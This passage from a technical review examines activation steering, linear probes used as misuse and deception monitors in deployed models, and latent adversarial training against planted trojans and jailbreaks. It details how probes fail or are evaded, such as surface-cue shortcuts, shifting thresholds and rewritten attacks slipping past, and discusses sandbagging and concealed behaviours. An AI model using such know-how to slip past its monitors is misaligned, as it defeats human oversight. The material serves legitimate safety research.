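|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Seeking wealth | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
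| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

The curved method did better in seven of eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of eight free-text comparisons. The paper's evidence for curvature is also weaker than it looks. To measure curvature, the paper divides the estimated length of the shortest path between two activations along a learned surface by the straight-line distance between them. But it measures the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates of a separate network. If that network halved every distance, the ratio would be 2 even for a flat surface.

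More direct evidence that the right direction varies across activation space comes from dividing one model's activations into clusters and calculating a steering vector for each. The clusters' vectors differed considerably from the overall vector. However, this analysis used acceptance of correction in the small Llama model, the one multiple-choice case where the straight vector did better, so following local directions doesn't necessarily help even when they differ.

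In Phi-3.5-mini, the straight vector changed no multiple-choice behaviour by more than 2.9 percentage points, which makes it a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues found that a straight vector can work much better when it is trained instead of averaged. On a test of choosing between a psychopathic and a normal answer, Gemma-2-9B scored 50% without steering, 53% with a difference-of-means vector, and 97% to 99% with a single straight vector trained by any of three methods. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 55% with the difference-of-means vector and 88% to 98% with the trained ones. The failure of a difference-of-means vector is therefore poor evidence that no straight direction works. A convincing case for curved steering would have to compare it with a trained straight vector at that vector's best strength.

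### Side effects on other concepts

A vector that reliably changes the intended behaviour can also change others. If the direction d for one concept has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction f for another, a push of length 1 along d also moves the activation by 0.5 along f. A push along d − 0.5f would avoid this and needs to be only 15% longer to have the same effect along d. But when there are more features than dimensions, no push can avoid them all, so the practical aim is to find the one whose side effects do the least harm.

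Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the harm from moving an activation h to x as the average squared change along all other feature directions f:

average of (fᵀ(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with Σ = average of ffᵀ.

Nobody has a complete list of features, so COAST replaces Σ with the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations. This penalizes changes along directions in which ordinary activations are large. COAST keeps the activation's length fixed, sets its cosine with the target direction to a chosen value, and searches among the activations that meet both conditions for the one with the smallest penalty.

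In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six general tests. But the data points came from several steering strengths, and stronger steering would probably both raise the cost and lower accuracy. So the correlation doesn't show that we can use the cost to tell which of two equally strong pushes is safer.

A comparison with plain rotation does test this. Rotation also fixes the length and the final cosine, but it takes the shortest route and ignores Σ. On a task that required changing how often models refuse, the two methods were almost tied:

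| Model | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

At the same success rate, COAST was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than adding a vector. Since rotation performs almost as well, most of this advantage probably comes from controlling the activation's length and final angle, and little from Σ.

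The choice of Σ may be the weak point. For one behaviour at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 directions in which activations vary most with the 15 to which the model's output is most sensitive. The two sets overlapped no more than random sets would. A method that protects the directions with the largest activations could therefore fail to protect those that most affect the output.

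### One direction that works in several settings

The strongest evidence that a straight direction can keep its meaning comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). They collected honest and dishonest responses from Llama-3.3-70B in 50 scenarios and trained a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. They used the classifier's weights as the steering direction and steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of its boundary. They did this either by moving the activation to a fixed target on the honest side or by reflecting it across the boundary.

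They then used the same direction in four other settings:

| Setting | Comparison | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score on the MASK benchmark | 53.6%, unsteered | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games of Among Us won by the honest team, with only the deceivers steered | 49%, unsteered | 95% | 80% |
| Hidden behaviours discovered in models trained to conceal them | about 40%, with an earlier honesty vector | 80–90% | 80–90% |
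| MASK score after fine-tuning on risky financial data had made the model less honest | 46.2%, unsteered | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In the last two settings, the direction came from the original model and still worked after some fine-tuning had changed the weights. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that straight directions only work locally, but they cover only honesty, which may have an unusually consistent direction.

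Herbster and colleagues also compared the two selective methods, reflection and fixed-target steering, with uniform steering, which adds the vector to every token. All three restored honesty and compassion to similar levels when a system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. Uniform steering reduced general abilities the most and reflection the least. Fixed-target steering preserved them in most cases but reduced them when steering Llama towards honesty, where many neutral tokens lay near the boundary.

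The two selective methods differ in smoothness. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the fixed target is at 3. The fixed-target method moves a token at −0.1 by 3.1 but doesn't move a token at 0.1, so it adds a discontinuity to the model. Reflection at its standard strength moves the first token by only 0.2, and its correction shrinks to zero at the boundary. This could explain why reflection is gentler on neutral text.

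Steering that works across settings can still fail on individual inputs. The rise in the MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2% could mean that 27.6% of answers became honest and none became dishonest. It could also mean that 37.6% became honest and 10% became dishonest. Comparing each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question, and counting both kinds of change, would show which happened.

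## Linear probes: reading a concept with a flat boundary

Herbster and colleagues steered with an honesty direction taken from a linear classifier. Such a classifier, or linear probe, can also be used as a monitor. It has no side effects on the model and takes almost no compute to run, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed probes against misuse. But a probe is only useful if its boundary lies close to where the behaviour changes, including on new text.

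### The score and how fast it can change

A probe computes a score from an activation h:

s(h) = wᵀh + b.

The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. The probe flags an activation if this probability exceeds a threshold, usually ½, which corresponds to a score of zero. Training requires activations hᵢ with labels yᵢ, equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Logistic regression, a common method, chooses w and b to minimize

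−Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(s(hᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(s(hᵢ)))],

often with a penalty on large weights. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, also test two simpler methods. Difference in means sets w = μ₊ − μ₋, the same vector that the standard steering recipe uses. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance within the classes, which reduces the weight on noisy directions.

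A perturbation δ changes the score by

s(h + δ) − s(h) = wᵀδ = ‖w‖‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and δ. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the change is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, and ‖w‖ is the score's Lipschitz constant. The probability changes by at most a quarter of that, because the logistic function's slope never exceeds ¼. A perturbation perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged, however long it is.

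The model's response has no comparable limit. A short move perpendicular to w leaves the probe's score unchanged but could cross a routing boundary or a plateau boundary.

### A threshold in the wrong place

On the worked curve, the behaviour switches at x = 1. Suppose the training activations form two equally large groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The group without the behaviour is centred on x = 0, and the group with it is centred on x = 1.6. LDA then puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, at 0.8.

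| Activation x | Probability according to the probe | True probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 99.97% | 50% |

The probe flags an activation at 0.9 with 98% confidence, although the behaviour has a probability of only 12%. The probe's log-odds rise by 1.6/0.2² = 40 per unit of x, twice as fast as the behaviour's. This steepness depends only on the averages and spread of the training data, so it does not measure where or how sharply the model switches.

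A test set drawn from the same two groups would not reveal the error. Only about 1 activation in 1,500 would fall between 0.8 and 1.0, and every threshold from 0.6 to 1.0 would be more than 99.9% accurate. The error matters once a new kind of prompt, or an attacker, produces activations in the gap. The error can also be a missed detection, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. If the second group were centred on 2.6, the threshold would be 1.3, and the probe would fail to flag an activation at 1.2, where the behaviour is 98% likely.

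Thresholds of real probes transfer badly between datasets. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training set, XSTest, pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because these received lower scores. This shows that scores shift between datasets, but because the labels describe the prompts rather than the models' behaviour, the result can't show how far the threshold was from a switch in behaviour.

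### Concepts arranged in a circle

A flat boundary suits a concept that varies along a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. By their measures, the circle of days is close to irreducible.

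They trained a probe to read the day as a point on a circle, with the target [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)] for day number α. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The models therefore use the circle to compute the answer.

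Within the plane of such a circle, a straight line can separate a group of days from the rest only if the days are neighbours. It can separate Monday to Wednesday, for example, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Smaller groups also leave a narrower gap for the line. On a circle of radius 1, the gap is 0.85 between three neighbouring days and the other four, but only 0.38 between one day and the other six. For one month out of twelve, it is 0.13. Directions outside the plane can make more groups separable, but the model may not use those directions in its calculation.

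The circle is less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around it in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven plateaus. The response was smoother at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered around the circle and found gradual changes. Their result therefore doesn't show that the circle is continuous for the network as a whole. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the logits of the day names, but a weaker version remained without them.

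Gupta and colleagues also looked for prompts that produce activations between two days. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" did not produce them. As the two days became equally likely, activations stayed near one of them and moved 21% to 27% closer to the circle's centre. This inward shift could cause errors in a linear probe for a single day. If the probe's threshold lies halfway across the gap of 0.38, it detects the day only when the reading is at least 0.81. A Monday activation that starts on the circle and moves inwards by 25% gives a reading of 0.75, so the probe would miss it even though Monday is still the nearest day.

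### Scores that move with the context

Context can move whole groups of activations together, as well as adding interference from other active features. Gupta and colleagues took about 33,000 web excerpts ending in the name of a day and measured how far each activation lay from its day's average. The typical distance was 0.65 of the circle's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The typical distance fell to 0.23, so most of the scatter came from the preceding text shifting all seven days in the same way.

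A fixed boundary can't correct for such a shift. If the scatter follows a bell curve and is equal in all directions, a boundary halfway between two neighbouring days would misclassify about 16% of activations. Subtracting each context's average would reduce this to about 0.3%. A monitor can't easily make this correction, because it would have to run the model on several versions of every text.

A conversation can even reverse a probe's output. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They took the activation at the answer and measured the margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's, summed over all questions. In some training prompts, they told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth, so that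 the probe would not simply learn which answer the model was about to give.

After a conversation in which the model appeared to make mystical claims about chakras, the margin still became negative for questions on that subject, but it stayed positive for general science questions. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. When the prompt was an argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and small in the 4-billion one, which suggests the problem may be worse in larger models, although the study covered few conversations.

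Mallen and colleagues had found a more hopeful result in models they fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes only on prompts containing "Alice", where the models answered correctly. On Bob's prompts, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that followed Bob's errors and one that followed the truth, and 75% when they trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. Fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers may leave its earlier representation of the truth largely intact, whereas a role in a conversation seems to change what the direction measures.

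### Surface cues

Probes can also learn something other than the intended concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones in seven models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on malicious prompts from other datasets. One Llama-3.1-70B probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so it labelled almost all of them harmless.

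Two further tests indicate that the cause was the probes' heavy reliance on the form of the request. Simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, so labelling those datasets requires almost no understanding of harm. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When the prompts were reworded to change the sentence pattern, the figure rose to between 83% and 100% in the cases they tested.

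This training set-up was close to a worst case, because all harmless prompts came from one source and all malicious prompts from another, so any difference in style between the sources predicts the label perfectly. XSTest removes much of this shortcut, and Tsatsos's probes did better there. On types of prompt left out of training, their AUC was 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. But on OR-Bench their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

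Deception probes have the same problem. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the new data scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information that the first probe missed.

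They then restricted the probe to a few of the directions along which the training activations vary most. When they used labelled examples from the new data to choose 8 to 15 of these directions, but still fitted the weights on role-playing alone, the AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. So a usable flat boundary existed, but ordinary training had picked a different one. They also chose directions without any new data, by asking a language model to describe each one and judge whether it would generalize. Keeping the 19 best-rated directions raised the AUROC to 0.881 and 0.662 on the same two sets.

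Even perfect transfer can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.000 for a lie detector trained on one subject, such as geography, and tested on science or history. But the prompts followed the same templates in every subject, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the templates. A stricter test would change the form of the lie as well as its subject.

### Probes in deployed systems

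The main reason to use probes at scale is that they need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

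*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The basic linear probe averages the scores of all n tokens in the prompt. Averaging makes the probe extremely smooth, since changing one token's activation by δ moves the average by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/n, but it also dilutes short attacks. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and all others score −1. The average is 2 if there are 100 other tokens, but −0.999 if there are 900,000.

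Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The experiments show both dilution and this rise in false alarms. Except where noted, the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets and penalizes false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

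| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten to avoid detection, missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
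| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The rolling attention probe passes each activation through a small nonlinear network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, so its boundary is no longer flat. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. Neither change prevented deliberate evasion, and the rolling probe still missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

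Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still linear, but it reads all layers at once and checks the response as the model writes it. Its training labels cover whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty. If two responses begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of ½ on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ at position t, and weight the loss at each position by

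e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all positions),

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that look harmless then count for little, while a confident false alarm is costly. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the attack success rate was lowest with both changes and all layers, at about 1.4%.

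Both companies combine probes with larger classifiers. In Gemini's version, the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the uncertain ones. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Anthropic sends every exchange that the probe scores above a threshold to a second classifier, then averages the two scores. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Hired testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that got it to answer all eight target questions in substantial detail. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probe contributed.

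A second classifier can correct a misplaced threshold only if it receives the affected cases. On the worked curve, the probe's probability lies between 10% and 90% only for x from about 0.75 to 0.85. A rule that sent only these uncertain cases to the second classifier would miss the false alarm at 0.9. Sending everything above the threshold would catch that error, but neither rule would help if the behaviour switched well below the threshold.

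### Reusing a probe after further training

Developers often release several models that share one base model, and retraining a probe for each takes time and labelled data. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model trained on text from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

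Geometry explains part of this tolerance. If the two classes form equal round clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° this is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from their angles. Some of the rotation was probably into directions perpendicular to w, which don't affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts.

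The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous on the reasoning models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. AUC doesn't measure this problem, because it stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Anyone who reuses a probe should therefore measure its false alarms on the new model and reset the threshold.

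Herbster and colleagues found that steering directions for honesty can also survive fine-tuning. Tsatsos cites similar results for directions that detect hidden triggers, which worked across models with the same base but not across different bases. These comparisons use finished models, so they don't follow a probe through training, where a feature could gain or lose its direction suddenly, as in the small networks Elhage and colleagues studied. Testing a fixed probe and a fixed steering vector on closely spaced checkpoints around such a change would show whether they fail gradually or all at once.

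### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe may read a concept well along a direction that the model does not use. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates three properties. A concept is weakly decodable if a probe works on new data of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the inputs that determine the concept. It is steerable if changing the activation along the probe's direction has the same effect on behaviour as changing those inputs.

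*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why reading and steering can require different directions. The best probe under LDA's assumptions is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within each class and Δμ is the difference between the class averages. This generally points in a different direction from Δμ. Suppose an activation has two entries, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The concept raises only the first entry, by 1, so Δμ = (1, 0). LDA gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second entry cancels the noise the two share. This reduces the error rate from 31%, using the first entry alone, to 13%. But steering along w would also lower the second entry, which the concept leaves unchanged.

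Time of day is a real example. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early" and "very late" move a day's activation slightly towards the previous or next day on the circle. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift, but moving an activation halfway to the next day changed Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Almost all of the activations' variation with time of day also lay outside the plane.

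Smoothness can sometimes help explain why a probe succeeds but steering fails. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly from a model that always answered falsely in one kind of context. Adding the readout's direction had no effect on any of 1,000 trials at each strength tested. The model may not use that direction, but a direction it does use could have given the same result if the pushes were too small to leave a plateau. They were at most 8.6% of the activation's typical length, which would turn it by about 5 degrees, while plateaus in GPT-2 extended to about 40 degrees.

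Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that make a model perform a task with over 90% accuracy, even though the model's output layer decodes them into incoherent words. The vectors seem to encode what to compute rather than the answer. A trained probe might still read them.

In other cases, the same direction can be used both to predict a behaviour and to change how often it occurs. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B that predicted with 87% accuracy, before the model wrote anything, which of two ways it would respond. Adding the probe's direction raised the frequency of the behaviour from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the natural frequency by more than half. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

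Training can also favour directions that work for both detection and steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds the directions where changes most affect later layers, then trains a probe restricted to them. This made steering much more effective, especially in early and middle layers, and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. This loss may be worth accepting in a monitor, because a probe that reads a direction the model doesn't use could stop detecting the behaviour after further training, even if the behaviour stayed the same.

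## Latent adversarial training: searching a ball around each activation

Latent adversarial training changes a model's weights, unlike steering and probing. If its search finds the right perturbations, training could push the boundaries of unsafe behaviour further from ordinary activations. But the search covers a limited distance and follows gradients, which are close to zero on a plateau.

### The training loop

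The untargeted version that Casper and colleagues tested looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation δ of length at most ε. An exhaustive search of a ball in thousands of dimensions is impossible, so training alternates between an approximate search and a weight update:

1. Choose one or more layers, a radius ε and a number of search steps.
2. Run the model on a batch of prompts and record the activations at those layers.
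3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and take a small step in the direction that makes the model behave worse.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the chosen number of steps.
5. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to reduce the loss at h + δ.
6. Continue with the next batch.

Casper and colleagues also keep every entry of the perturbed activation within the range of the batch's unperturbed activations, which makes the search less likely to end in an irrelevant part of the space.

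*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, uses a radius of 6.0, perturbations at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24, 16 search steps with a learning rate of 0.001, and 500 training steps. The number of search steps can limit the perturbation more tightly than the radius does. If these are plain gradient steps, they can cover a distance of 6 only if the gradient has an average length of at least 375.

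### From untargeted to targeted searches

Casper and colleagues wanted to remove faults that developers don't know about. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that produce a fixed wrong output, in three models and then trained the models on clean data. During this training, they applied worst-case perturbations to the inputs or word embeddings, worst-case perturbations to a hidden layer, or random perturbations to a hidden layer.

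The measure was the area under the curve of best trade-offs between ordinary and robust performance. In an image classifier, hidden-layer perturbations improved this area by 68% more than input perturbations did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for triggers that were pasted patches. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers that were natural features, and about 1% in a text classifier. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the better method for removing trojans depended on the training data. Under some settings, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched.

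Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for known kinds of misbehaviour. Each training prompt comes with a harmful response r and a harmless response c. The search minimizes

−log P(r | h + δ) − log(1 − P(c | h + δ)),

which makes the harmful response more likely and the harmless one less likely. The weight update minimizes the same expression with r and c exchanged, plus a second loss that preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary, unperturbed text. They perturb only the prompt's tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius.

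Six kinds of harmful prompting succeeded 9% to 49% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B, 0% to 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 0% to 7% after training with perturbations of both the embeddings and four hidden layers. The score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. These results don't show how much the hidden-layer perturbations contributed. In Llama-2-7B-chat, embedding perturbations alone had already lowered every success rate to 4.3% or less. The combined method took about 9 times as much computation as refusal training, compared with more than 6,500 times for R2D2, which trains on optimized text attacks.

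The evidence on hidden triggers is stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models, each with a trigger that switches off its harmlessness, and trained them without using the triggers. They compared ordinary preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, with the same training under targeted perturbations. Adding the perturbations greatly reduced the effect of all five triggers. For one trigger, responses scored −12.9 on a separate model that rates harmlessness before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and +2.7 after training with perturbations. This contrasts with the untargeted results, although the models and training data also differed.

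### Radius and gradient on the worked curve

This training protects a deployed model only if four conditions hold. The radius must be large enough to reach the dangerous region, and following the gradients must lead there. The perturbed activations must resemble states that real inputs can cause, or at least use the same internal mechanisms. Finally, good behaviour inside the ball must carry over to dangerous activations outside it.

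The first two assumptions can fail separately, as the curve from the worked example shows. On that curve, the behaviour switches on at x = 1, and the search again starts at x = 0.

| Radius | Highest probability of the behaviour in the ball | Loss on the correct answer there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.98 | 4.0 |

With a radius of 0.8, even a perfect search finds almost nothing to correct, and the weights hardly change. With a radius of 1.2, the ball contains a serious failure, but the search still has to find it. The untargeted loss has a slope of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at the start, so plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.01 would take about 120 million steps to reach the switch. A targeted search uses log p, whose slope is 20(1 − p), and reaches the switch in about five steps.

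The logarithm helps because it cancels the flattening caused by converting log-odds to a probability. Both terms of Sheshadri and colleagues' search loss cancel this flattening. On the worked curve, where the model either shows the behaviour or doesn't, both terms equal −log p.

The logarithm can't cancel flattening inside the network. Let u be the part of the push that remains after the hidden layers, and let the probability depend on u instead of x. By the chain rule,

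slope of log p with respect to x = 20(1 − p) × (slope of u with respect to x).

If the hidden layers have removed the effect of the push, the second factor is close to zero. In the earlier example of plateau formation, each layer moves a position t to 3t² − 2t³. If t starts at 0.05, the combined slope of five such layers is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, which is still negligible when multiplied by 20. Rescaling every step to a fixed length would help in one dimension, but with thousands of dimensions, slopes in irrelevant directions would determine the step's direction.

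Real plateaus are less flat than this example, and gradients in real models carry information, as Kumar and Ahuja found for small patches. The success of targeted training also suggests its searches often find useful perturbations. Stalling on a plateau is therefore only a possibility inferred from plateau measurements, and it has not been demonstrated in this training. One could test for it by recording the loss at every search step and comparing the result with searches that start from random points in the ball or from a long push along a known steering vector.

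### Choosing the radius and the layer

Plateau measurements also suggest that some radii are too small. A perturbation of length ε can turn an activation of length L by at most arcsin(ε/L). Plateaus in GPT-2 small extended to about 40 degrees in random directions, and turning an activation that far takes a radius of at least 64% of the activation's length. For an activation of length 20, a radius of 6 allows a turn of only 17 degrees. Such a radius may still be large enough, because a search should find more sensitive directions than random ones, but judging it requires knowing the activation's length.

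Sheshadri and colleagues observed the opposite problem when they tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Perturbing an earlier layer required a smaller radius, because with a larger one the search kept undoing the removal and the model failed to unlearn.

A round ball may also have the wrong shape, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues tried measuring perturbations relative to this variation, using Mahalanobis distance. When they used the resulting ball to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, the unlearning was weaker but its trade-off with general ability was better. They also changed which weights the training could adjust, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the shape. Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between using ordinary and normalized distances.

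The choice of layer and tokens can matter as much as the radius. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small correction to a classifier's activations instead of changing the full model's weights. The classifier had to label film reviews as positive or negative despite optimized text added at the end. A correction in a late layer worked much worse than one in an early or middle layer, probably because the disturbance had already spread. Correcting only the last token left a 61% attack success rate in Pythia-1.4B, while correcting the last 20 tokens reduced it to 26%. This difference arises because attention carries disturbances from earlier tokens to the last one.

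He et al. also prove a limit on this leakage, but they assume that attention weights have a finite Lipschitz constant near the undisturbed activations. This assumption is reasonable for normalized inputs, but the limit is useful only if the constant is small, and the bounds on attention from Castin et al. suggest it may not be.

### When the search goes wrong

He et al. also give the clearest example of a failed search. To save computation, they searched for perturbations in a copy of the model with some MLP neurons removed, then used those perturbations to train the full model. The table shows how often optimized text still fooled the trained classifier. Without a defence, the text fooled the classifier 97% of the time.

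| Neurons removed from the copy | How they chose the neurons to remove | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 26% |
| 25% | Least effect on the loss | 33% |
| 25% | At random | 95% |
| 50% | Least effect on the loss | 89% |
| 75% | Least effect on the loss | 95% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high after 25% of the neurons were removed, however those neurons were chosen. A developer who checked only this accuracy would not notice that the training had given almost no protection. The cause here was a poor copy of the model, not a plateau, but any search that follows uninformative gradients could fail the same way.

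Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of search fits the worked curve. In Llama-3-8B, an untargeted search, which only made refusals less likely, gave similar or slightly weaker protection than a targeted search against most attacks, and much weaker protection against two. It also did less damage to general ability. Vanishing gradients could explain the weaker protection. But a targeted search also exposes the model to the specific behaviour it should avoid, which might help even if both searches had equally good gradients.

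### From the ball to real prompts

Casper and colleagues consider it an advantage that the ball includes activations no real input produces. However, training may be wasted on activations that never occur.

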